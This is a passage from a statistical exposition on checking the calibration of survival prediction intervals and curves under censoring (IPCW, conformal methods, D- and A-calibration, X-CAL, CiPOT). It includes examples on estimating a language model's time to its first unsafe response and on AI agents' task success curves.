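because among survivors H equals β on average. Wang and colleagues weight each observed death by 1/G as before, which leaves the expectation unchanged. Setting the sample total to zero and solving for β gives

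β̂ = Σ [Δ_i H_i / G_i] / Σ [Δ_i / G_i],

where both sums include only patients still under observation after τ, and G_i is the probability that patient i remained uncensored until death.

This probability covers the whole time since the start of follow-up, so the weights also compensate for patients lost before τ. Wang and colleagues let the probability depend on each patient's measurements up to that time, because patients whose test results are getting worse may be more likely to leave the study. If censoring doesn't depend on the covariates, the part of G before τ is the same for everyone and cancels.

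Late prediction times leave few deaths to count. In the exponential example, about 135 of 1,000 patients are still under observation after one year, and only about 68 of them have an observed death later. Wang and colleagues faced the same shortage in a trial of 929 colon cancer patients, of whom about 51% were censored. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of the patients and tested 80% intervals on them:

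| Prediction time | Observed deaths only | IPCW | Deaths per test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.0% | 80.0% | 90 |
| 3 years | 76.1% | 80.3% | 30 |
| 5 years | 68.4% | 76.7% | 10 |

Coverage among observed deaths was lower than the IPCW estimate at all three times, and the difference grew with time. The 5-year estimate is the average of 200 random splits, and its reported standard error of 1.3 percentage points describes only the variation from splitting the same data repeatedly. The whole trial had roughly 50 deaths after year 5, and 50 independent, equally weighted cases would give a standard error of about 6 points. The data therefore can't show whether the 5-year intervals were too narrow.

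### Large weights

The weights in the exponential example grow without limit. A death at three years has a weight of 20, and one at five years has a weight of 148. As a result, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the lower bound's coverage has infinite variance, even though it is unbiased.

For a lower bound, the analyst can avoid this by weighting the misses instead of the hits:

coverage = 1 − (1/n) Σ Δ_i 1{T_i < L_i} / G(T_i | X_i).

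Every miss happens before the bound, when few patients have been censored, so no weight in the example exceeds 1.11. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.98 percentage points, compared with 0.95 without censoring.

If the analyst knows every patient's censoring time, including for those who died, the method in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* can be used. It keeps only patients whose censoring time C is at or after their lower bound L, because for all of them it is known whether the event came before the bound. It weights each by 1/P(C ≥ L | X) to restore the original mix of patients. To keep these weights small, it also limits how late the bound can be for patients whose follow-up is likely to be short. With 1,000 calibration cases, the largest estimated weight is about 7.

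The method can't be used directly when nobody recorded how long follow-up would have lasted for patients who died. Sesia and Svetnik fill in those missing censoring times with a machine learning model and then apply a weighted conformal method. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (2025) instead constructs lower bounds by estimating coverage with a confidence bound, and requires only that some patients remain under observation up to the prediction bound.

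Calibrating two-sided intervals requires data on late deaths, so large weights are harder to avoid. Wang and colleagues point out that if one patient has more than a fraction α of the total weight, a 1 − α interval method calibrated with those weights must cover that patient. Such patients usually died late, so the intervals become very wide. In a trial of 312 people with primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease, predictions from the start of follow-up required the widest available interval in 6.5% of the random splits at the 80% level, 54% at the 90% level and 91% at the 95% level. Capping the weights reduces the problem but can bias the estimated coverage.

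### When the censoring model is wrong

The weights also have to be right. If an analyst in the exponential example assumes that censoring is half as frequent as it really is, late deaths get too little weight, and the Hájek estimate for the correct lower bound is 85.4% instead of 90%. If the analyst assumes censoring is one and a half times as frequent as it really is, the estimate is 94.9%. Weighting the misses is much less sensitive to these errors, with estimates of 90.3% and 89.7%, because G is close to 1 before the bound under either assumption.

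Wang and colleagues simulated how errors in the censoring model affect the intervals' calibration. They evaluated 90% intervals on patients with known event times, using a standard regression model for censoring that didn't match how the simulation generated it. When about 54% of patients were censored, coverage was noticeably below 90%. In another simulation, patients' changing measurements affected both survival and censoring. Intervals for survivors at time 3 had 89.9% coverage when the weights used the full measurement history, and 91.7% when they used only the measurements at the start and at time 3.

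An analyst can repeat the evaluation with different censoring models. When Wang and colleagues did this for the two trials, almost all the coverage estimates changed by at most two percentage points. This suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but all the models could be wrong if censoring depends on something nobody measured.

Doubly robust estimators give some protection by adding a survival model. Let O_i be the time of death or censoring, whichever came first. Let h_i(u) be the probability, according to the survival model, that patient i's interval contains the survival time if the patient is still alive at u. Patient i contributes

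[Δ_i H_i + (1 − Δ_i) h_i(O_i)] / G_i(O_i) − ∫ h_i(u) λ_i(u) / G_i(u) du,

with the integral from 0 to O_i, where λ_i(u) is the censoring rate at u for a patient not yet censored. The estimated coverage is the average contribution.

The first part now includes censored patients, using each patient's probability of a hit because the actual result is unknown. The weights on the observed deaths already represent these patients, so the first part alone would count them twice. The integral corrects this by subtracting what the censored patients add on average.

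In the exponential example, everyone who reaches the lower bound contributes 1.006, no matter when they later die or leave the study. Patients censored before the bound contribute between 0.9 and 1.006, and those who die before it contribute between −0.106 and 0. The average contribution is 0.9. The large weights have disappeared because h is 1 once a patient has passed the bound.

The estimator approaches the true coverage if either the censoring model or the survival model is right. Farina and colleagues show that the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so reducing both errors tenfold reduces the bias about a hundredfold. Candès and colleagues prove a similar property for their method of constructing lower bounds.

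If both models are wrong, the estimate can be wrong. The method still assumes that censoring is independent of survival given the covariates. For forecasts that use repeated measurements, the survival part needs a model of how the measurements change over time. Wang and colleagues considered this too difficult for evaluating coverage in their two trials and used ordinary IPCW.

### Upper endpoints beyond the end of follow-up

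Weighting cannot recover deaths that the study had no chance of observing. Suppose the study in the exponential example closes after two years, when 13.5% of patients are still alive. The upper end of the central 90% interval is the time when only 5% are still alive. That time could be three years or thirty, depending on how long the remaining patients live.

IPCW fails here because G is zero after two years. The correct interval runs from 0.051 to 3.0 years. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of its coverage is 81.5% because it omits deaths after two years, while the Hájek estimate is 94.2% because it shifts their weight to earlier deaths. Assuming independent censoring, the data show only that coverage is between 81.5% and 95%. The coverage of the lower prediction bound is unaffected, because the study follows patients long past 38 days.

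Many survival models don't extrapolate beyond the last observed event, so their survival curves stop falling there. If a patient's curve levels off above 5%, the upper end of a central 90% interval is undefined, and the software reports it as infinite. The interval is then a 95% lower bound, so its coverage should be close to 95%, not 90%. A parametric model, such as an exponential curve, always gives a finite endpoint, but beyond the end of follow-up that endpoint depends on the assumed shape.

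Most conformal survival methods therefore provide only lower bounds. Yi, Xiao and colleagues, in *Survival Conformal Prediction Under Random Censoring*, use inverse probability weights to find an upper endpoint as well, but this requires some observed late deaths to weight. Another approach fills in the censored survival times using the fitted survival model and treats them as known. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, warn that this can fail when the survival model is inaccurate. In the exponential example, this approach would check the 90% upper bound against the model's own predictions in about half the cases.

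Restricting the horizon changes the question to one that the data can answer. Cwiling and colleagues predict min(T, τ), the survival time up to a fixed horizon τ. Everyone still under observation at the horizon has a known outcome, namely τ, so the weights become

- 1/G(T) for a death observed by τ,
- 1/G(τ) for a patient still under observation after τ,
- 0 for a patient censored before τ.

With a two-year horizon, no weight in the example exceeds 7.4. Cwiling and colleagues use these weights in split conformal prediction, taking a weighted quantile of the errors instead of an ordinary one. They prove that coverage reaches the nominal level in large samples if the censoring model is right.

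However, an interval for the restricted time gives no information about survival after the horizon. In the example, more than 10% of patients reach two years, so a 90% interval can run from 0.105 to 2 years, which contains the same information as the 90% lower bound.

### Dynamic prediction intervals

*Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (Carvisiglia, Ranciati and Signorelli, 2026) compares two ways of making 90% intervals for survival times from a patient's measurements up to a prediction time. Both begin with the same model, which summarises each patient's measurement history and predicts a survival curve from the summary. The simpler method inverts the curve, taking the times when it reaches 95% and 5% as the ends of the interval.

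The other method adjusts those two percentages by conformal calibration:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement and refit the model.
2. Choose one observed event at random, with probabilities proportional to the IPCW weights.
3. Record the survival probability that the refitted model gives at the time of that event.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 5% and 95% quantiles of the recorded probabilities in place of 5% and 95%.

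If the model is correct, the recorded probabilities are uniformly distributed and the adjustment changes little. D-calibration tests for this uniformity (see the next section). If too many events happen at low predicted survival probabilities, the adjustment moves the upper end of the interval to a later time.

Carvisiglia and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets for each setting, with about 20%, 35% or 50% of patients censored. They deliberately generated survival times that violated the model's assumptions. Because the simulation produced every event time, they could calculate coverage directly for those of the 10,000 validation patients who were still under observation at the prediction time. The table shows results for the milder violation of the assumptions, with 1,000 training patients. "Cut" means the interval ends no later than the last event in the training data.

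| Censoring | Prediction time | Inverted curve | Inverted, cut | Conformal | Conformal, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 4 | 89.7% | 89.5% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| 35% | 2 | 91.1% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| 35% | 4 | 91.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 93.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 4 | 93.3% | 78.6% | 88.0% | 78.2% |

With 50% censoring, the inverted curves had coverage above 90% largely because many intervals had no finite upper end. Once cut, these intervals covered only about 80% of event times. Conformal calibration did not improve this figure, although its cut intervals were about 9% shorter. Neither method could do much to cover events later than the last one in the training data. One-sided lower bounds had coverage between 89.6% and 91.2% in every row for both methods.

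Calibration helped more in the hardest setting, which violated the assumptions more strongly and had 20 kinds of measurement, some of them irrelevant. With 50% censoring and predictions at time 4, calibration raised coverage of the cut intervals from 61.5% to 72.6%. With the same violation but only three kinds of measurement, coverage rose from 68.2% to 69.8%.

Carvisiglia and colleagues focus more on one-sided upper bounds, where calibration seems to help more. In the last row's setting, they report that coverage of the 90% upper bound rose from 41.1% to 57.9%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. The inverted two-sided intervals end no earlier than the one-sided bounds and had 93.3% coverage, so more than half of all event times would have to fall between the one-sided bound and the upper end of the two-sided interval. More likely, the calculation counted infinite upper bounds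 as misses, although they are hits under the paper's definition. If so, the improvement reflects fewer infinite bounds and not necessarily better coverage.

### Time to a dementia diagnosis

Carvisiglia and colleagues also applied the methods to 1,643 participants in ADNI, the study used for the Alzheimer's model discussed earlier. None had dementia at the start, and 404 received a diagnosis during follow-up. The model used 21 repeated measurements to make predictions at two, three and four years, with five-fold cross-validation.

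They calculated coverage only among people with a diagnosis. The second column below shows coverage for an interval from a lower limit to the last diagnosis time in the training data. The nominal level is 90%.

| Method and prediction time | Coverage from lower limit | Coverage of upper bound | Infinite upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted curve, 2 years | 71.8% | 96.4% | 80.7% |
| Conformal, 2 years | 86.8% | 92.7% | 75.0% |
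| Inverted curve, 3 years | 68.2% | 97.4% | 86.2% |
| Conformal, 3 years | 84.1% | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| Inverted curve, 4 years | 68.9% | 98.1% | 88.8% |
| Conformal, 4 years | 85.4% | 95.1% | 84.2% |

The conformal intervals' coverage is closer to 90%, but this doesn't show that they are better. About three-quarters of participants had no diagnosis by the end of follow-up. In an exponential example with that much censoring, a correct 90% lower bound would cover only 66% of observed events. The inverted curves' coverage of about 70% could therefore come from roughly correct lower limits, and the conformal limits could be too early. But dementia times may not follow an exponential distribution, so the comparison doesn't show that the inverted curves are better either. Carvisiglia and colleagues accept that coverage among diagnosed people does not estimate coverage for everyone.

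The upper bounds, by contrast, look better than they are, because people with a diagnosis are mostly those who developed dementia early. An infinite upper bound can also never be too low. A similar conformal method that used only measurements from the start of the study produced fewer infinite bounds (66% to 74%). Some infinite bounds may be appropriate, because many people never develop dementia.

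### When the evaluator controls the censoring

In medical studies, the analyst has to estimate how censoring works, but sometimes the analyst can choose the censoring mechanism, as in the following example. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) studies how many responses a language model can give to the same prompt before one is unsafe, for example because it contains toxic language. The "survival time" T is the position of the first unsafe response in the sequence, and censoring happens when the evaluator stops generating responses.

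If each response to a prompt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first 105 responses are all safe with probability 90%, so the 90% lower bound on the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one is 106. The method also allows later responses to depend on earlier ones, but it requires independent prompts from the same distribution.

A regression model first estimates quantiles of T for each prompt. Calibration then chooses which quantile to use as the bound, in four steps:

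1. For each calibration prompt, take a fairly late estimated quantile, such as the 20% quantile, and cap it at a fixed maximum. This is the number of responses needed to test the candidate bounds.
2. With probability π_i, generate responses until one is unsafe or the number is reached. Otherwise generate none.
3. For each candidate quantile, add up the misses among the tested prompts, weighting each by 1/π_i, and divide by the total number of calibration prompts.
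4. Choose the highest quantile for which the estimated miss rate is at most 10% there and at every lower quantile.

The evaluator chose every π_i, so the weights are exact and don't depend on a censoring model that could be wrong. Large weights can still make the estimate unstable. Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimise the average weight for a given budget of responses. If no probability reaches 1, π_i is then proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses needed, so a prompt that needs four times as many responses is half as likely to be tested.

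A simpler design draws each prompt's stopping point from the same geometric distribution, regardless of the prompt. If the budget averages 100 responses per prompt and a bound is 500, fewer than 1% of prompts reach the bound, and each of those has a weight of about 150. With the same budget, if every prompt needs 500 responses, the other design tests a fifth of them in full, each with a weight of 5. The evaluator must fix the stopping point before seeing any responses, because otherwise censoring could depend on T.

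Davidov and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 prompts and known probabilities of an unsafe response, so they could calculate the true coverage. The uncalibrated quantiles missed the 90% target. Coverage under the geometric design was far below 90% with small budgets and above 90% with large ones. Coverage under the optimised design stayed close to 90% and varied least over 20 runs.

Davidov and colleagues then tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 99,442 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts data set, each the opening of a sentence. The model completed the sentences, and a toxicity classifier labelled each response. The experiment needed about 30 million responses. On the test prompts, they generated as many responses as the predicted bound required, up to 2,400.

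The optimised method's bounds were always below 2,400, so every test prompt could be scored as a hit or a miss. Its coverage was close to 90% at every budget and varied little over five runs. The uncalibrated and geometric methods sometimes gave bounds above 2,400, and a prompt with 2,400 safe responses could not then be scored. For these methods, Davidov and colleagues plotted one curve counting such prompts as misses and another counting them as hits. True coverage on the test prompts lies between the curves. The uncalibrated bounds were too conservative, with coverage above 90%. The geometric method's bounds were invalid and highly variable at small budgets.

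These results apply to the classifier's labels, which may differ from human judgements of toxicity. The guarantee is also marginal, so if a company selected only the prompts with the highest lower bounds and allowed more responses to them, coverage among those prompts could be below 90%. Davidov and colleagues also warn that users' prompts can change over time, so bounds calibrated on old prompts may no longer have the right coverage.

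## Checking the whole survival curve with D-calibration

Counting hits checks one interval at a time, but a survival model predicts a whole curve. D-calibration (distribution calibration) checks the curve using one number per patient, the predicted survival probability at the time of death, S(T | x). This number is one minus the PIT value, so it is also uniform between 0 and 1 if the model is right.

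As with PIT values, the distribution of these numbers gives the coverage of many intervals at once. For example, values above 0.9 belong to patients who died before their 90% lower prediction bound, so such values should make up 10% of all values.

### The ten-bin test

Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018) turned this property into a test in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*. They illustrate it with four cancer patients, each with their own predicted survival curve. One had a predicted median survival of 85.5 months and died at 43.4 months, at a predicted survival probability of 85%. Another had a predicted median of 4.7 months and died at 7.5 months, at a probability of 30%. The first patient died early relative to their own curve and the second died late, even though the first lived almost six times as long. The other two died at probabilities of 60%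 and 13%, so one death fell in each quarter of the probability range, as expected on average if the model is calibrated.

The test divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and counts the deaths N_k in each. With n patients, all followed until death, every bin should hold about n/10, and the test statistic is

χ² = Σ (N_k − n/10)² / (n/10).

If the model is right, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. A model passes if its statistic is below 16.9.

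Suppose every patient's survival is exponential with a median of 12 months, but a model predicts a median of 24. The predicted survival probability at death is then the square root of the true one, so the bins hold 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19% of patients instead of 10% each. With 200 patients, these percentages give a statistic of 66, and the model clearly fails. (This figure and similar ones below use average bin counts and ignore chance variation.)

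### Spreading censored patients over the bins

If a patient is censored at time c, the later death must fall at a survival probability below S(c | x). Haider and colleagues spread the patient evenly over that range. For a patient censored at a predicted survival probability of 0.65, the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 receives

(0.65 − 0.6)/0.65 = 0.077,

and each of the six lower bins receives 0.1/0.65 = 0.154. The seven parts add up to one patient.

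Spreading censored patients evenly is correct if the model is right and censoring is independent of survival given the covariates. Haider and colleagues prove that each bin then still holds 10% of patients on average, as long as the survival curves have no flat stretches. If the model is wrong, the spread is also wrong and hides part of the error, because D-calibration fills in the missing deaths from the model being tested. IPCW instead uses observed deaths to represent censored patients.

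The extreme case is a patient censored at time zero, when the survival probability is 1. This patient adds 0.1 to every bin. If the test set consists entirely of such patients, the bins are equal and the statistic is zero, so any model passes. Haider and colleagues point out this weakness themselves. The test also becomes weaker when only some patients are censored at time zero. With 100 patients followed until death, the model that doubles everyone's survival has a statistic of 33. Adding 100 patients censored at time zero, who provide no information, halves it to 16.5, just below the limit.

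Short follow-up has a similar effect on the lower bins. If every patient's curve is still above 0.3 when the study closes, no observed death can fall in the three lowest bins. Those bins contain only the evenly spread weight of censored patients, so the test can't detect a fault in the tail of the curve.

### A-calibration

Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025) explain in *A-calibration* that the problem arises because D-calibration assumes the model is right when calculating both the observed and the expected counts for the chi-squared test. Their alternative, A-calibration, adapts a goodness-of-fit test that Michael Akritas designed for censored data in 1988. It counts only observed deaths and adjusts the expected number for censoring.

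For example, the curve for the patient censored at a survival probability of 0.65 fell from 1 to 0.65 during observation. Under the model, the expected number of deaths for a patient who remains alive and under observation while the curve falls from a to b is ln(a/b). The patient therefore adds 0.105 expected deaths to the top bin, 0.118 and 0.134 to the next two, and 0.074 to the part of the fourth bin above 0.65. The patient adds nothing to the lower bins because observation ended before the curve reached them. A patient censored at time zero adds nothing to any bin.

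With O_k observed and E_k expected deaths in bin k, the statistic is

Σ (O_k − E_k)² / E_k,

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom if the model is right. Its 5% limit is 18.3.

The table compares the two statistics for 200 patients and the model that doubles everyone's survival, with exponential censoring independent of survival.

| Patients censored | D-calibration (limit 16.9) | A-calibration (limit 18.3) |
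|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 100 |
| 50% | 28 | 50 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 |

With 80% censoring, the model would usually pass D-calibration even though it predicts twice the true median survival. The data would include about 40 deaths where the model implies 20, and A-calibration compares these two numbers directly.

Simonsen and Waagepetersen compared A-calibration and D-calibration on simulated data, with 20,000 repetitions for each setting. A 5% test should reject a correct model 5% of the time, but with 1,000 patients and 20% of them censored, D-calibration did so only 1.7% of the time. Rejecting too rarely also makes a test less likely to detect wrong models, but this explained only part of A-calibration's advantage, because A-calibration still detected more of them after its false alarm rate was lowered to match. When the shape of the predicted curve was off by 20%, A-calibration detected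 the error almost every time with 1,000 patients, even with half of them censored. D-calibration did slightly better in a few settings with little or no censoring.

They also compared three models on 2,982 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, of whom 57% were censored. The average p-values over 5,000 random splits were:

| Model | A-calibration | D-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull model using age only | 0.019 | 0.34 |
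| Weibull model using all predictors | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Random survival forest | 0.34 | 0.70 |

An average of p-values is not a p-value, but the contrast for the age-only model is large. This model also appeared poorly calibrated on other measures.

A-calibration has its own limits. The choice of bins is arbitrary, and Simonsen and Waagepetersen have not proved that the method works when follow-up has a fixed maximum length, although it did well in their simulations. No practical model is exactly right, so with a large enough test set, the test will reject even a useful one. They therefore suggest a p-value cutoff of 1% when a yes-or-no answer is needed, and warn against comparing p-values between data sets of different sizes.

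### Calibration at one time point

A doctor who wants to know a patient's chance of surviving five years needs the curve to be right at five years. Single-time calibration, which Haider and colleagues call 1-calibration, checks this in four steps:

1. Choose a time t*.
2. Sort patients by their predicted probability of surviving to t* and divide them into ten equal groups.
3. In each group, compare the number of deaths by t* with the number the model predicts.
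4. Combine the differences in the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, Σ (O_j − n_j p_j)² / [n_j p_j(1 − p_j)], where group j has n_j patients, O_j deaths and an average predicted risk of death p_j.

For example, the model that doubles everyone's survival predicts a 29% risk of death within 12 months, but the true risk is 50%. A group of 20 patients would have about 10 deaths instead of the predicted 5.9, which adds 4.1 to the statistic. If some patients are censored before t*, the analyst can estimate each group's deaths from its own Kaplan–Meier curve, which avoids using the model to fill in the missing outcomes.

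Ten groups are a coarse summary, so many analysts instead draw a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. The average vertical distance between that curve and the diagonal is called the integrated calibration index. Censoring complicates the smoothing, and van Klaveren, Austin and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data*.

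A model can pass either kind of check and fail the other. Haider and colleagues describe a model that gives four patients a 75% chance of surviving to a certain time and another four a 25% chance. Half of each group survives to that time, so the model fails single-time calibration. But four of the eight deaths fall in the upper half of the predicted curves and four in the lower half, so the model passes a two-bin version of D-calibration.

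The same thing happened in their tests on real data, which compared six models on eight medical data sets of 170 to 2,402 patients each. The last five columns of the table show how many data sets each model passed on single-time calibration, at times ranging from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the recorded survival times.

| Model | D-calibration | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
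| Kaplan–Meier | 8 of 8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Multi-task logistic regression | 8 of 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cox regression with regularisation | 7 of 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Random survival forest | 5 of 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cox regression | 3 of 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weibull regression | 3 of 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every model passed D-calibration on the two data sets with the most censoring (84% and 86%). On one of them, a breast cancer data set, the random survival forest passed with a p-value of 0.76 but failed single-time calibration at all five time points. Both checks used the same predictions, so the way D-calibration spreads censored patients evenly may explain part of the difference.

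The Kaplan–Meier method gives every patient the same curve, so single-time calibration can't sort patients into groups. The D-calibration p-value for Kaplan–Meier was 1.000 on all eight data sets. Even a correct model should sometimes get a low p-value by chance, so these results are suspiciously good. Censoring makes the bins more equal than they would be by chance. The way Haider and colleagues split the data probably contributed too. They sorted patients by survival time before assigning them to cross-validation folds, which made the training and test data unusually alike.

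### X-CAL as a score and a training penalty

A p-value is a poor measure of how badly a model is calibrated because it depends on the number of patients. X-CAL, from Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021), in *X-CAL*, is based on the squared differences between the bins' shares and their widths:

Σ (share of patients in bin k − width of bin k)².

With ten bins, as Chen notes, this is the chi-squared statistic divided by 10n. The model that doubles everyone's survival scores 0.033 with any number of patients, while its chi-squared statistic rises from 66 with 200 patients to 330 with 1,000. A correct model doesn't score exactly zero on real data because of chance. Without censoring, its average score is 0.9/n, or 0.0045 with 200 patients.

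Goldstein and colleagues use the score while training the model. Training usually relies on small changes to the model's parameters, but a bin count changes only when a patient crosses a boundary. They therefore replace the count with the smooth function

σ(γ(u − a)(b − u)),

where u is the predicted probability at death, a and b are the ends of the bin, σ is the logistic function, and γ is 10,000. For the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the function is almost 1 at 0.65, exactly one half at either end and almost 0 at 0.71. They add the resulting penalty to the usual likelihood objective with a weight that the modeller chooses.

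In their experiments, the penalty improved D-calibration without a large loss in likelihood or in the ranking of patients by risk. But *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024) states that training penalties for calibration often harm the ranking significantly. This can happen because predicting the population's survival curve for every patient gets the same ideal D-calibration score as predicting each patient's correct curve. The penalty alone therefore doesn't train the model to distinguish between patients.

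X-CAL spreads censored patients the same way D-calibration does. In the example with 80% censoring, the score of the model that doubles survival falls from 0.033 to 0.005, even though its predictions are just as wrong.

### A benchmark on 49 data sets

Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on real data in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*. They compared two versions of Cox regression, three tree-based methods and five neural networks on 49 data sets. The data sets ranged in size from 26 to 100,000 cases, and in censoring from none to about 95% of cases. The table shows how often D-calibration rejected three of the ten methods.

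| Method | At most 40% censored | At least 80% censored |
|---|---|---|
| CoxNet (regularised Cox regression) | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepHit (neural network) | 33.8% | 13.3% |

Heavily censored data give a model less information to learn from, so better calibration is unlikely to explain the drop. Dening and colleagues attribute it to the spreading of censored cases. X-CAL scores also improved as censoring increased, with a rank correlation of −0.40 across data sets. They conclude that X-CAL is still useful for comparing models on the same data, but its absolute value is unreliable under heavy censoring.

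The rejection rates come from few data sets. The DeepHit figures match 22 rejections in 65 tests and 6 in 45, which probably means 13 lightly censored and 9 heavily censored data sets with five test folds each. Folds from one data set are not independent, and the data sets differ in more than censoring. The simulations by Simonsen and Waagepetersen vary only censoring, so they are stronger evidence that censoring causes the loss of power.

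The benchmark also tested how the choice of settings affects calibration. Most methods have settings, such as the size of a neural network, that the analyst chooses by comparing results on validation data. The usual criterion is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can score well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. The integrated Brier score measures the squared error of the survival probabilities.

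Dening and colleagues chose each method's settings three times, by the concordance index, the integrated Brier score and the mean absolute error of predicted survival times. This made 1,470 experiments. The table shows the estimated change in X-CAL from switching away from the concordance index, where a reduction is an improvement. (Unregularised Cox regression has no settings to choose.)

| Method | Settings chosen by Brier score | Settings chosen by absolute error |
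|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −92% | −82% |
| SurvTRACE | −86% | −66% |
| DeepHit | −53% | +42% |
| CoxTime | −42% | −57% |
| DeepSurv | −27% | −43% |
| CoxNet | −15% (unclear) | +5% (unclear) |
| CoxKAN | −8% (unclear) | −1% (unclear) |
| Random survival forest | −4% (unclear) | −6% (unclear) |
| Gradient boosting | −3% (unclear) | +8% (unclear) |

Choosing by the Brier score clearly improved calibration for five of the nine methods and didn't clearly worsen it for any. Concordance changed by less than 0.01 for each of these five. Some gains look bigger as percentages than they are, though. The median reduction in the score itself was 0.094 for XGBoost and 0.043 for SurvTRACE, but 0.005 or less for the others.

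Some experiments failed because they ran out of time or memory or were numerically unstable. Dening and colleagues found the same main results using only the data sets on which every method finished. They also conclude that calibration is mainly a property of the model, because their controlled factors explain 71% of the variation in X-CAL. This conclusion goes too far, because those factors include data set size and censoring rate as well as the choice of method.

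### Distribution calibration within groups

Kaplan–Meier's perfect record shows that D-calibration is a marginal check, like a PIT histogram for a whole population. Qi and colleagues give an example in which a model passes this check but is miscalibrated within groups. Six patients fall into three bins, two in each, but one of the two patient groups has nobody in the top bin. Conditional calibration requires the predicted survival probabilities at death to be uniform within each group.

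To measure this, they adapt worst-slab coverage to whole curves. They use a quarter of the test set to search for the slab of patients with the worst calibration, and then measure calibration for that slab in the other three quarters:

Cal = average over levels ρ of [share of patients with S(T | x) ≤ ρ, minus ρ]².

This split requires a large test set. In some data sets with fewer than 1,000 cases, the search found a slab that contained at least a third of the patients in the first part but none in the second. Qi and colleagues therefore used this measure only on their ten larger data sets.

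Their repair, called CiPOT, is a form of split conformal prediction that relabels the heights of the predicted curves:

1. Fit any survival model on one part of the data.
2. For each held-out patient, record the predicted survival probability at death.
3. Find the quantiles of these probabilities.
4. For each level ρ, move the point where a new patient's curve crosses the ρ quantile to height ρ.

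For the model that doubles everyone's survival time, half the recorded probabilities are below 0.71. The repair therefore relabels 0.71 as 0.50, the true probability of surviving to the time at which the model predicts 0.71. With enough data and no censoring, the repair makes this model exactly right at every level.

The repair applies the same relabelling to every patient, so it can't correct opposite errors in different groups. If a model's predictions are too optimistic for one group and too pessimistic for another, but the overall bins are equal, the repair changes nothing. Qi and colleagues prove that conditional calibration approaches the ideal as the data grow, but only if the original model approaches the true curves, so they mainly show that the repair does not harm such a model.

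Censoring weakens the repair as well as the test. CiPOT gives each censored patient evenly spaced values between 0 and the survival probability at censoring, which again assumes that the model is right. In the earlier example with 80% censoring, the repair relabels 0.71 as 0.63 instead of the correct 0.50. This error remains however large the sample is, even though censoring is independent of survival.

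Qi and colleagues tested the repair with seven survival models on 15 data sets. It improved marginal calibration in 95 of 104 comparisons, 50 of them significantly. It improved worst-slab calibration in 64 of 69 comparisons, 29 of them significantly, and made it significantly worse in one. The concordance index was unchanged to three digits in 75 of the 104 comparisons, lower in 22 and higher in 7, but none of the differences were significant. Since the calibration measures also spread censored patients evenly, the improvement on heavily censored data may be smaller than it looks.

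They also compared CiPOT with their earlier repair from *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024), which shifts points on the curves along the time axis and fills in censored survival times from a Kaplan–Meier curve. CiPOT was better calibrated on the worst slab in 51 of 69 comparisons. The earlier method tended to do better when the original model was badly miscalibrated. This fits the example above, because CiPOT relies on the original model to fill in missing deaths and the earlier method doesn't.

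Researchers still don't routinely check calibration within groups. The benchmark by Dening and colleagues reports calibration only for whole test sets. An analyst can run A-calibration separately in each group chosen in advance, but with ten bins and an average of five expected deaths per bin, each group needs at least 50 observed deaths.

### One population curve, many individual hazards

Covariates limit how finely patients can be grouped. Within the finest groups, even data on an unlimited number of patients cannot show how each individual's risk changes over time. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given time among those who have not yet had it. A population's hazard may fall because each person's hazard falls, or because people at high risk have the event first, leaving those at lower risk.

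AI agents make a useful example because, unlike patients, they can attempt the same task again. Measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and treat the point in the task where an agent makes a fatal mistake as its survival time. The success rate at each length is then a survival curve. Suppose that this rate is

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/2)

for tasks of t hours, so the agent succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. At least three explanations fit this curve exactly:

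- **Falling hazard:** all tasks are equally difficult, and the hazard falls during the task. It is 1/(2 + t) per hour, or 50% per hour at the start and 25% per hour after two hours.
- **Constant hazard:** each task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are harder than others. The hazards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 per hour.
- **Rising hazard:** the hazard rises in proportion to the time already spent on the task, and tasks differ even more in difficulty. The success rate for a single task is exp(−θt²), where θ varies between tasks so that the average is again 1/(1 + t/2).

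A forecast that uses S(t) for every task passes D-calibration in all three cases. Running the agent once on each of a million new tasks would estimate the curve more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish between the explanations.

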